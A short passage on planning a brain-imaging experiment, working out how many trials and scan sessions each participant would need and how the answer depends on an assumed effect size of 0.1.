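Four groups of 784 trials make 3,136 trials, which would take nearly nine hours at ten seconds each. Cross and colleagues fitted 310 trials into a session, so this would take about ten sessions. An ordinary study is much shorter. For example, *Mapping expectancy-based appetitive placebo effects onto the brain in women* used 152 food choices per person.

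The figure of 0.1 is an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If the true figure were 0.05, each person would need four times as many trials, or about 40 sessions, which is the most that any participant completed for the Natural Scenes Dataset. Existing scans, such as those from Cross and colleagues, could supply a better estimate before the experiment starts.

Ten sessions per person are needed only to get a separate result for each person. Each result is in units of that person's own values, so researchers can average the results of all 12 people without their differences in taste cancelling out. If the effect is similar in everyone, about 260 trials per person would be enough to detect the average effect, so a pilot could use one session per person.
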